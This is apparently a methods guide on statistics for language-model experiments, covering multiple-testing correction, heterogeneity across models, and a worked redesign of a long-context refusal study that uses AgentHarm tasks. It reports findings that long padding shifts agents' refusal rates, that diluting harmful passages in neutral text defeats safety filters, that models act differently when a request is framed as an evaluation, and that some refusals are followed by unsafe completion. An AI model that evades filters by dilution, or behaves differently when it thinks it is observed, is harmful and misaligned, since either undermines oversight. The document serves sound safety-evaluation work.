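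Registration protects less when the model already exists, because the researcher can run the whole experiment privately before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the experiment and then running it on the first suitable model released afterward. They tested this on two questions with known answers. The share of peer reviews from 2020 written by AI should be zero, and people should eat less on the second of two ordinary days about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets.

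The diet result supports running a confirmatory test, but it is weak evidence that misleading prompts stop working on new models. A false finding there meant that the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and random choices would reach that threshold 31 percent of the time. Chance findings would therefore fail to repeat in 69 percent of cases, which is close to the measured figure. In the registered test, six of the seven combinations that had misled the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

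If a claim is about a particular existing model, waiting for a new one doesn't help, but researchers can choose the prompt on one set of items and test it on items that weren't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this separation for researchers who use models to label text. The second set also has to be large, because Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported gain but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

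Lin's workflow for psychology research, first posted in July 2025, combines these precautions. Lin recommends Holm's method for a small family of main contrasts and the Benjamini–Hochberg method for a limited set of exploratory tests. For open-ended exploration, Lin advises reporting only descriptions and confidence intervals, without claiming significance. Researchers should disclose every variant they tried, including abandoned prompts. Because developing prompts takes trial and error, they can register the development plan first and add the final protocol before the main experiment.

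In their memory study, posted in October 2026, Liu and Ding follow much of this advice. They registered families of tests and used Holm's method within them for tests that gave every filtering method the same number of memories. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for comparisons across models. They left other registered comparisons uncorrected and said so. In a separate comparison of two ways to present the same memories, one of nine tests had a p-value of 0.043, which rose to 0.39 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction they hadn't registered.

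Liu and Ding also registered the minimum effect that would count as success. Their main filtering method had to reduce failures by at least 10 percentage points without lowering accuracy on any task by more than 3 points. It reduced failures by 8.8 points, with a p-value of about 4 in a trillion, but lowered accuracy on personalized requests by 6 points. They reported that the method had missed both targets, which the p-value alone would not have shown.

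### The case against heavy correction

Strict thresholds make real effects harder to detect, and in safety research a missed harm can do more damage than a false alarm. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.1. By the same calculation, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the factor is about 1.75 for 12 tests and 2.6 for 180. Correction can also seem arbitrary, since a length effect may lose significance only because the same researchers also tested three positions.

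Partial pooling is an alternative that adjusts the estimates instead of the thresholds. It moves each condition's estimated effect toward the average for all conditions, and moves noisy estimates further:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \bar{\delta} + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(\hat{\delta}_k - \bar{\delta})$$

Here $\hat{\delta}_k$ is the estimate for condition $k$, $\bar{\delta}$ is the average over conditions, $s^2$ is the variance of the true effects and $e^2$ is the sampling variance. Suppose 12 conditions lower accuracy by 3 points on average, the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. A condition with a measured loss of 12 points then has a pooled estimate of 5.8 points. Hu and Tang tested a similar adjustment on winning prompts chosen with 16 items. It reduced the average overstatement of the prompts' advantage from 5 points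 to within 0.6 points of zero.

Pooling assumes the conditions are similar enough that results from one help estimate the effects of the others, so it can hide a real exception, such as one padding that does far more harm than the rest. Hu and Tang found that modeling the true effects as normally distributed was less accurate when a few rewrites were disastrous. Pooling also needs every variant the experimenter tried, so it cannot correct for unreported ones.

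Correction reduces statistical power only slightly when the main family of tests is small, and large effects usually remain significant. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports 48 tests of whether models flag errors more often when the prompt assigns the earlier reasoning to a different role. After correction with Holm's method, 28 were still significant. Of the 12 combinations of model and task, the number with at least one significant result fell only from 10 to 9.

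When models perform similarly, whether a difference is significant depends more on the correction and the analysis used. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after it. In another reasonable analysis of the same answers, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, narrowly missing the threshold of 0.0033. Results just above and just below a threshold provide practically the same evidence, so the estimated difference and its confidence interval are more useful than whether the result is significant.

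## When models respond differently

When Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad problems, accuracy fell in all five models. The standard errors and p-values in this table are calculated from the published percentages, as if the two conditions were independent.

| Model | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | Drop in points | Standard error | p-value | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
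|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.003 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 6.7 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.20 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.36 | 14% |

When each model is tested separately, gpt-oss and Qwen show significant drops and the other three don't. These results don't support the claim that the added text harms only those two models, because Qwen's drop and Gemma's differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of about 4.5.

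### Testing the difference directly

To show that two models respond differently, the experimenter has to test the difference between their effects. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the drops in models A and B, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{d_A - d_B}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}}$$

For gpt-oss and Gemini, the ratio is 7.3/4.3 = 1.7, which gives a p-value of 0.09. Their gap is the largest among the ten possible pairs, so even the most favorable comparison is not statistically significant before any correction for multiple tests.

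Similar effects can have very different p-values. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two equally precise experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, whose results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. The p-values for gpt-oss and Kimi are similar to these, and the p-value for the difference between the two models is 0.20.

The mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 studies whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111, the researchers tested males and females separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference between the sexes. Only 48 compared the effects directly and found support for the title, and in another 18 the direct comparison contradicted the title.

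An experimenter who has the answers to individual problems can run a better test. For each problem, the experimenter subtracts one model's change from the other's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. A regression can do the same for several models at once by including an interaction between the model and the added text.

### Measuring the spread across models

Comparing every pair of models quickly produces many tests. Cochran's Q for heterogeneity (a different statistic from the Cochran's Q that extends McNemar's test) asks a single question: do the effects vary more than sampling error would explain? For $k$ models,

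$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(d_j - \bar{d})^2}{\mathrm{SE}_j^2}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average drop, with each model weighted by $1/\mathrm{SE}_j^2$. If all the models have the same true effect, Q averages $k - 1$.

The pooled drop on the olympiad problems is 5.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.8 to 8.2. Q is 3.3 on 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.51), so the spread is compatible with one common drop.

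Two other statistics describe heterogeneity:

- The between-model variance, written $\tau^2$, is the variance of the true effects. When the standard errors are similar, it is roughly the variance of the observed effects minus the average squared standard error, or zero if that is negative.
- I-squared, $\max(0,\ 1 - (k-1)/Q)$, estimates the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences.

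Both are zero here, but five models are too few to establish that the true effects are equal. The 95 percent interval for the between-model standard deviation $\tau$, computed by a standard method, runs from zero to about 7 points. If $\tau$ were 3 points, Q would be significant only about 30 percent of the time, and I-squared would be zero about 28 percent of the time.

I-squared is also biased in small samples. With seven studies, it averages 12 percent when there is no heterogeneity and can average as little as 52 percent when the true figure is 80 percent (von Hippel, 2015, *The heterogeneity statistic I² can be biased in small meta-analyses*).

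Paired data could change the result for the olympiad problems. Treating the conditions as independent implies that between 30 and 43 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong, depending on the model. The published averages don't show the actual percentage. If 15 percent of answers changed for every model, the standard errors would be about 1.9 points and Q would be about 8.5 (p = 0.08). With 25 percent, Q would be 5.0 (p = 0.29).

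All five models also answered the same problems. If the Shakespeare text tends to make the models fail on the same problems, their drops will rise and fall together from one sample of problems to another. Q will then be too small, and the interval for the pooled drop will be too narrow. Resampling whole problems, keeping all the models' answers to each one together, corrects both errors.

The five reductions in reasoning length are all significant, but they clearly differ in size, ranging from 14 to 51 percent. Their p-values correspond to effects more than 6 standard errors from zero. If the percentages in the table were also that far from zero, the gap of 37 percentage points between gpt-oss and Gemini would be more than 4 standard errors wide. This estimate is rough because the published test uses ranks, not averages.

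### Predicting the effect on a new model

A confidence interval for the average effect doesn't show how much the next model might lose. For that, researchers use a prediction interval. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average effect in a random-effects analysis, which lets the true effect vary between models. For five models, $t_{k-2}$ is 3.18. The next table applies the formula to the olympiad problems and to GPQA Diamond, where the same five models answered 198 science questions with the same kind of added text. The GPQA figures leave out the small gain in precision from running each question twice.

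| | Olympiad problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest drop | 2.5 and 9.8 points | 0 and 20.7 points |
| Q on 4 degrees of freedom | 3.3 (p = 0.51) | 15.5 (p = 0.004) |
| I-squared | 0% | 74% |
| Between-model standard deviation | 0 points | 6.4 points |
| Average drop, random effects | 5.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 2.8 to 8.2 | −1.2 to 11.9 |
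| 95% prediction interval for a new model | 1.1 to 9.9 | −18 to 28 |

The average drops are almost the same, but on GPQA the prediction interval for a new model runs from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 28. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from gpt-oss, which lost 20.7 points while no other model lost more than 3.6. Without it, Q falls to 0.7 on 3 degrees of freedom. The prediction interval for the olympiad problems is too narrow because it is calculated as if $\tau$ were exactly zero, when zero is only an estimate.

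I-squared can't replace this interval. According to *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026), an I-squared of 90 percent could occur when all effects are beneficial or when they range from benefit to harm. I-squared also rises with the number of questions, because sampling error shrinks while the true differences stay the same.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) proposes reporting the expected share of cases with a meaningful benefit or harm. For GPQA, a normal distribution with the figures above implies that Shakespeare would improve accuracy in about a fifth of models. None of the five models improved, so this estimate reflects the assumption of a normal distribution more than the models' behavior.

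### Partial pooling across models

Partial pooling, described earlier as an alternative to strict correction, can also improve estimates for individual models by moving them toward the average. On GPQA, it reduces the drop for gpt-oss from 20.7 to 15.5 points and raises Gemini's from 0 to 1.0. On the olympiad problems, it gives all five models the same drop of 5.5 points because $\tau$ is estimated as zero.

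Neither result is fully convincing. The first shrinks an outlier that may be real, and the second treats a poorly measured $\tau$ as if it were known. A hierarchical Bayesian model deals with the second problem by averaging over all plausible values of $\tau$. For a context experiment, it could take this form:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \alpha_j + u_i + (\delta + v_j)\,x, \qquad v_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

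Here $x$ is 1 when the prompt contains the added text and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $u_i$ is the easiness of problem $i$, $\delta$ is the average effect of the text, and $v_j$ is how far the effect on model $j$ differs from that average. The effects are in log-odds.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends models of this kind for evaluation data, especially when there are fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses them to decide when an evaluation has enough data, so that it can direct further runs to the items where the model's behaviour varies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet. It fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks,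 and chose the pooled version because that version predicted held-out data better.

With only five models, the result depends heavily on the prior, the probability distribution assigned to $\tau$ before seeing the data. In one HiBayES example, the prior gives less than a 5 percent chance that the standard deviation between subject areas exceeds 0.2 log-odds. That example had thousands of answers to outweigh the prior, but with five models the same prior would nearly guarantee the conclusion that they all respond alike. Researchers should therefore report the results under several priors.

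Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent when one's 95 percent interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under this rule, imprecise estimates make models more likely to count as equivalent, because a wide interval can contain many others. A model tested on a dozen questions might have an interval from 40 to 90 percent, and it would then count as equivalent to any model whose interval falls within that range. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating an interval for the difference between the two models and checking whether it lies within a margin set in advance.

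### When the average describes no model

An average can be misleading when effects have opposite signs. Rodionov and colleagues tested four versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the MATH-500 problems. Three are successive checkpoints of the reasoning version, taken after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, after preference training (DPO), and after the final reinforcement learning. The fourth, Instruct, answers without a separate reasoning stage.

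| Olmo 3 version | Tokens alone | Tokens after Shakespeare | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 925 | 1,162 | +26% | −1.4 points |
| Think, after SFT | 2,671 | 1,908 | −29% | −3.1 |
| Think, after DPO | 3,051 | 2,437 | −20% | −2.5 |
| Think, final | 3,664 | 2,859 | −22% | −2.0 |

The average change in length is −11 percent, which is not close to the change for any of the four models. It would be useful only to someone who sends equal numbers of requests to all four. The changes are also not directly comparable, because the figure for Instruct covers the whole response, while the figures for the other models cover only the reasoning.

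Claiming that two effects have opposite signs takes more evidence than claiming that they differ, because each effect has to be clearly on its own side of zero. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the Instruct version of Olmo 3 with the base model it was trained from. They presented 20 requests either as part of a safety evaluation or as messages from a live user. Compared with the live wording, the evaluation wording lowered the base model's refusal rate by 10.7 percentage points (p = 0.011) and raised the Instruct model's by 4.3 points (p = 0.14).

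Burnat and Davidson conclude that training reversed the effect. But the true effect behind the 4.3-point increase could easily be zero, so these refusal figures are better evidence that training removed the base model's reaction than that it reversed it. The data on harmful answers support a reversal somewhat better. The evaluation wording made harmful answers 3.6 points less common in the Instruct model (p = 0.024) and 5.7 points more common in the base model (p = 0.055).

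They also tested directly whether the evaluation wording affected refusals differently in four other models than in Olmo 3 Instruct. Under their main judge model, the difference was significant for all four. When a second judge from another company classified the answers as safe or unsafe, the difference remained significant for only one. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from how a judge classifies each model's style of answer.

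### Looking for a cause without inventing one

When models seem to differ, it is easy to find a reason. On the olympiad problems, the models whose reasoning shrank most also lost the most accuracy. The rank correlation is 1 (p = 0.017). With only five models, any weaker rank correlation would have a p-value above 0.05.

The natural explanation is that the models lose accuracy to the extent that they reason less. Rodionov and colleagues' other conditions allow a check:

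| Test and added text | Rank correlation between shorter reasoning and lost accuracy |
|---|---|
| Olympiad problems, Shakespeare | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Shakespeare | 0.7 |
| Olympiad problems, one unrelated exchange | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, one unrelated exchange | −0.9 |

In the last condition, the order is almost reversed. Gemini lost only 0.9 points, although its reasoning shrank by 74 percent, the most of any model. Shorter reasoning may still harm a particular model on hard problems, but it doesn't explain which models lose the most points.

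Experimenters can avoid such false leads by naming a few possible causes in advance and testing each on data that didn't suggest it. Changing the suspected cause within one model is better still. For example, Qwen3.5-27B can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. On MATH-500, adding Shakespeare text shortened its reasoning by 53 percent with the mode on and its response by 19 percent with the mode off. This suggests that reasoning makes the effect larger. It also counts against the idea that models without reasoning generally write more after added text, as Olmo 3 Instruct did.

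The reasoning version of Olmo 3 already showed the effect after SFT, so neither DPO nor reinforcement learning is needed to produce it. Rodionov and colleagues then trained the SFT version further on examples, most of which began with irrelevant text. Afterward, 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortened its reasoning by only 2 percent, compared with 29 percent before, but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before. Their baseline had no extra training, so measuring how much the irrelevant text itself mattered would require a control trained on the same examples without it.

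The baseline can also make similar effects look different. Accuracy can't fall by more than 2 points from a baseline of 2 percent, or rise by more than 2 points from 98 percent. After Shakespeare, the SFT version of Olmo 3 lost 3.1 points from a baseline of 94.5 percent, and gpt-oss lost 9.8 points on the olympiad problems from a baseline of 73.8 percent. In both cases, the odds of a correct answer fell to about 0.6 times their baseline value.

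The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to combining medical studies, reports in *Chapter 10* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) that ratios are usually more consistent across studies than differences in percentage points. The olympiad results fit this pattern, since Q falls from 3.3 to 2.0 when the analysis uses odds ratios.

Baseline accuracy, meaning accuracy without worked examples, could also explain Ovcharov's correlation of 0.65 between the content-driven shift in a model's internal state and the benefit from examples. It predicts the benefit at least as well, with a correlation of −0.75. Mistral 7B, which gained the most, started at 6.9 percent on a task where guessing would get about 14. Part of the −0.75 correlation is automatic, because the benefit is accuracy with examples minus the baseline.

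### What a sample of models can represent

Leaving out one model of the ten can also change Ovcharov's correlation substantially. Ovcharov reports that the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.50 without Granite 8B, but by the published figures it rises to 0.86 (p = 0.003). Leaving out Llama 3.3 70B instead lowers it to 0.51 (p = 0.16). A study of this size should report the correlation with each model left out in turn.

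Models from one family aren't independent either, because they often share training data, methods and a tokenizer. Three of Ovcharov's ten models are Qwen3 models of different sizes. The clear gain from re-reading in both Llama 3 models is closer to one finding than to two. If 12 models come from four families of three, and effects within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 6 unrelated models. A hierarchical analysis can include a level for families, but with only two or three families it can hardly estimate how much families differ. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one family at a time.

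Researchers also choose models because they are popular, cheap or small enough to run. *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* explains that a prediction interval applies to a new case drawn at random from the same population as the cases already studied. Next year's models don't meet that condition, since their developers may have changed the training that produced the effect. A claim about "language models" based on five of them is therefore a forecast, and the best way to test it is to repeat the experiment on later models.

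A model's name doesn't fully identify what the experimenter tested. Rodionov and colleagues used the same provider for each model in every condition, which protects the comparison between prompts. But each of the five models had a different provider, so a difference between two models could partly come from the providers. Providers may also update models without notice, so a report should give the exact version, provider, reasoning setting and dates of the first and last requests for each model. Repeating some of the short prompts on the last day would help show whether a model changed during the experiment.

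## A worked design: do long contexts change refusals?

Language model agents carry out tasks with software tools such as search and e-mail, and their contexts grow as they work. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya et al., 2025) tested whether a long context changes how often agents refuse harmful tasks, and found large changes in opposite directions. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent, but the size of the drop is unclear because the abstract reports a fall to about 10 percent, while the main text says the rate halved, which would leave it near 40.

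### How the experiment worked

The tasks come from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 110 explicitly harmful tasks that each require two to eight simulated tools. Every task also has a harmless version on the same topic. A rubric gives partial credit for completed steps, and a judge model checks all of the agent's messages for refusals.

Hadeliya and colleagues used 44 unique tasks in their easiest form, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. They tested GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used four kinds of padding, placed either before or after the task.

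| Padding | How the researchers made it | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Tokens drawn at random, with the same sequence for every model | Resembles corrupted text |
| Non-relevant | Passages of fiction from one of five genres | Adds a story and a literary style |
| Relevant | Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the type of harm | Adds a sensitive subject and a factual style |
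| Multi-task | Other harmful and harmless tasks | Adds competing requests and an instruction to ignore them |

Lengths went up to 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 for GPT-5, which couldn't handle more. Each condition had at least three runs. DeepSeek's refusal rate mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent at every length of random padding.

The models also got worse at the tasks. Models with context windows of one or two million tokens had their performance fall by more than half on both harmful and harmless tasks, with severe losses already at 100,000 tokens. Grok's performance on the harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

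### What the results can and can't attribute

Chance doesn't explain the main changes. Even if the repeated runs added no information, a rise from 5 to 40 percent on 44 tasks would be more than four standard errors. Grok's fall would also exceed four standard errors, whether it ended at 10 or 40 percent. The experiment is therefore evidence that this padding changed refusals in these two models, as their providers served them.

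The evidence for individual types of harm is much weaker because the 44 tasks are split among eight categories, with only five or six tasks in each. DeepSeek refused none of the disinformation or copyright tasks, but zero refusals in six tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of almost 40 percent.

The padding conditions can't isolate the effect of relevance, because the relevant text is factual and the non-relevant text is fiction. Encyclopedia articles on related and unrelated subjects would make a fairer comparison. Some of the tasks in the multi-task padding are harmful, so the model might refuse one of those and not the main task. Padding after the task also increases the distance between the task and the answer, so comparing it with an unpadded prompt can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distance.

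An agent that has lost track of its task may say it can't help, which would look like a refusal, or it may produce text that is neither a refusal nor an attempt. Grok's refusal rate could therefore fall without the model doing more harm, and the collapse on harmless tasks makes this plausible.

The scoring rule could also change the measured refusal rate. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an AgentHarm set-up that counts a run as refused if the judge finds a refusal in any message. If the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, it will misclassify about 5 percent of runs with five messages and 18 percent of runs with twenty. Padding that makes agents write more messages will therefore seem to increase refusals.

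Finally, the provider may block a request before the model answers. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, most refusals from Anthropic's models came from the provider's content filter. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of such filters from the models' own behavior.

Length can also affect safety filters, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 filters. Average detection fell from 76 percent at 256 words to 25 percent at about 32,000. If a provider used such a filter, refusals could fall in long prompts even if the model behind it hadn't changed.

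Chen and colleagues also filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, and detection fell only from 85 to 68 percent. They conclude that dilution by harmless text matters more than length. But the copies gave the filters more harmful text to detect, which may have hidden part of the length effect.

### One main contrast and six conditions

A redesign should start with one main contrast. Here it is the refusal rate on harmful tasks after 100,000 tokens of neutral text, minus the rate after 200 tokens of the same kind of text. The short condition includes some padding because adding any text can itself affect refusals.

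| Condition | Added text | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 200 tokens of encyclopedia text on unrelated subjects | Before the task | Baseline |
| Long neutral | 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text | Before the task | Main contrast with short neutral |
| Random words | 100,000 tokens | Before the task | Shows whether the result depends on the filler |
| Repeated sentence | 100,000 tokens | Before the task | Shows whether the result depends on the filler |
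| Related text | 100,000 tokens of encyclopedia text on the task's subject | Before the task | Tests relevance against long neutral |
| Neutral text after the task | 100,000 tokens of encyclopedia text on unrelated subjects | After the task | Tests placement against long neutral |

The main contrast puts the padding before the task, which keeps the task next to the answer but moves it away from the start of the prompt. It therefore measures the effect of padding in that position, not of length alone. Each task should get its own encyclopedia passages, because a single passage used for every task could have an unusual effect that more runs with the same passage wouldn't reveal.

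### Harmless twins

Every harmful task needs a harmless counterpart with the same topic, tools and number of steps. In one AgentHarm task, the user asks the agent to order a fake passport, and in the harmless version, the user asks it to report a lost passport to a consulate. If padding raises refusals equally on both tasks, the model has become more reluctant or confused in general, but if refusals rise only on the harmful task, the change depends on the task being harmful.

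The contrast for this question is an interaction, calculated as the change in refusals on harmful tasks minus the change on their twins. Both tasks in a pair should get the same padding so that differences between passages mostly cancel out. When the padding is related text, the passage should fit both tasks.

AgentHarm's harmless tasks are a good starting point, but Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote them to keep refusals low. If a model almost never refuses these tasks, its refusal rate on them can barely fall, so experimenters should report the rates in all four cells as well as the interaction. They should also check that each harmful task and its harmless twin are equally difficult. They can compare the tools and steps each task requires, rather than success rates, because success on the harmful version also depends on whether the model refuses.

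### A score that separates refusal from failure

Each run should get exactly one outcome:

| Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Refusal because of harm | Declines and gives harm, law or policy as a reason, even if it also mentions a missing tool |
| Unexplained refusal | Declines without a reason |
| Inability | Says only that it lacks a tool or information, or can't find the task |
| Completion | Finishes the task according to the rubric |
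| Failed attempt | Works on the task but doesn't finish it |
| Off task | Answers the padding, repeats the instructions or writes nonsense |
| Blocked or broken | Returns a provider's filter message, a time-out or a software error |

The main refusal rate combines the first two rows, and the report should also give each row's rate separately. Earlier work uses similar categories. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools. On harmful AgentHarm prompts, Qwen3-8B gave both reasons about 12 percent of the time, so the rules need to assign such answers to a category. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) has a separate class for irrelevant or nonsensical output.

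Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks with the short text, completes 15 and fails at 5. With the long text, it refuses 10, completes 5 and goes off task on 85. Refusals fall by 70 percentage points, but the agent also completes fewer harmful tasks. A score that records only whether the agent refused would make this look like a severe loss of safety.

The experimenter should also record what the agent did before and after it refused. Hadeliya and colleagues found that long contexts increased the share of refusals that came after at least one tool call, especially for Grok. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o at first refused in 57 percent of adversarial test runs, but more than a quarter of those refusals were later followed by unsafe completion. The tool log is the best evidence of what happened, since *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that whether an agent refuses in words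 may not match whether its tool calls are safe.

Judge models should use the same categories and be checked against human labels. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares two candidate judges on 100 human-labeled answers, none of which appeared as examples in the judge's prompt. The check should cover every tested model, because a judge may label answers in one model's style more accurately than answers in another's.

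Judges can fail or refuse too. One judge in *RefusalBench* labeled 58 percent of answers "non-responsive", although many contained long technical text, and the main definition of refusal counted those answers as refusals. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a test while another declined none. That paper recommends worst-case bounds, which the experimenter can find by calculating the refusal rate twice, once counting every unlabeled run as a refusal and once counting none of them. If 5 percent of runs have no label, the resulting range is 5 points wide.

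Unreadable output from a safety filter can be equally misleading. WildGuard, one of the filters in *LongGuard*, correctly passed 84 percent of safe texts at the shortest length and 57 percent at the longest. But 40 percent of its outputs at the longest length were unreadable, and the scoring counted these as wrong. Much of the apparent rise in false alarms therefore came from formatting failures.

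### Order, strata and tests

Besides randomizing the order of runs and using one provider throughout, the experimenter can group the runs into blocks that each contain every condition for a few tasks. An interruption then affects all conditions about equally.

The task's harm category, severity and number of tools are suitable strata here. With five or six tasks in a category, the results are only descriptive. If the tasks come from several benchmarks, each benchmark should be a stratum.

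For an experiment with three models, a reasonable plan has two families of tests, each with one test per model. The first family contains the main contrasts, and the second contains the interactions with the harmless twins. Holm's method suits both families, and Benjamini–Hochberg is enough for the exploratory comparisons of fillers, relevance and placement.

The plan should treat each model's effect as a separate result, then test whether the effects differ. An average across models would hide opposite changes like those of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok.

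### How many tasks the experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the experimenter wants 80 percent power to detect a rise in refusals from 20 to 30 percent, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If each condition has different tasks and one run per task, the number needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{0.1^2} \approx 290$$

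The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the other bracket are the variances of a single answer in each condition.

Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 580 tasks per cell because the estimate combines the error of four cells. That is twice as many tasks per cell, and four times as many answers in total, as detecting a 10-point difference between two cells. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the same rule for testing whether a second factor eliminates an effect. If the factor removes only 70 percent of the effect, the test needs about four times the original number per cell.

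The better-known figure of 16 comes from a different comparison. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) compares the average effect over two groups with an interaction half the size of that effect. The interaction also has twice the standard error, so detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times the total sample. An interaction is easier to detect when the effect reverses between groups. If refusals rose by 10 points on harmful tasks and fell by 10 on their twins, the interaction would be 20 points and need only about 145 tasks per cell.

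Using the same tasks in every condition reduces these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers pairing and repeated runs. When each task has $m$ runs in both conditions, it becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2 \left(\sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, $\sigma_\delta^2$ is again the variance of the true effect across tasks, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances across runs of the same task in conditions A and B.

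The next table applies the formula to a rise from 20 to 30 percent. It assumes that half of the variance in each condition lies between tasks and that the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across tasks. For the interaction, it assumes that the harmless twins vary as much as the harmful tasks.

| Design | Tasks for a 10-point change | Tasks per cell for a 10-point interaction | Smallest change that 44 tasks can reliably detect |
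|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition, one run | 290 | 580 | 26 points |
| Same tasks, one run | 177 | 353 | 20 points |
| Same tasks, three runs | 80 | 160 | 13 points |
| Same tasks, ten runs | 46 | 92 | 10 points |

With ten runs per condition, 44 tasks are almost enough for the main contrast, but this assumes that the effect is similar from task to task. If the effect's standard deviation across tasks were 40 points, ten runs per condition would require 140 tasks. A pilot with several runs per task can estimate these variances. The *evalci* software (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates power for two proportions and can simulate tasks that are hard in both conditions, though its correlation setting is only a rough guide.

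Adding more tasks is the better solution where they exist. The four versions of each AgentHarm task don't help much, because they differ mainly in detail and hints. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 316 matched harmful and harmless pairs from three benchmarks: 101 from AgentHarm, 65 from a test of computer use and 150 from a test of household manipulation. Under the table's assumptions, running all 316 pairs twice would be enough for the main contrast and the interaction, even at Holm's strictest threshold for three models. The result would apply to this mixture of tasks, almost half of which are household ones.

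*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) divides an effect into parts using an experiment too small to support the division. The experiment measured whether agents broke formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points. Agents had either three basic tools, those tools plus 20 descriptions of cloud software, or those tools plus 20 neutral descriptions intended to match in length. Gamage attributes 62 percent of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B, to the meaning of the cloud descriptions.

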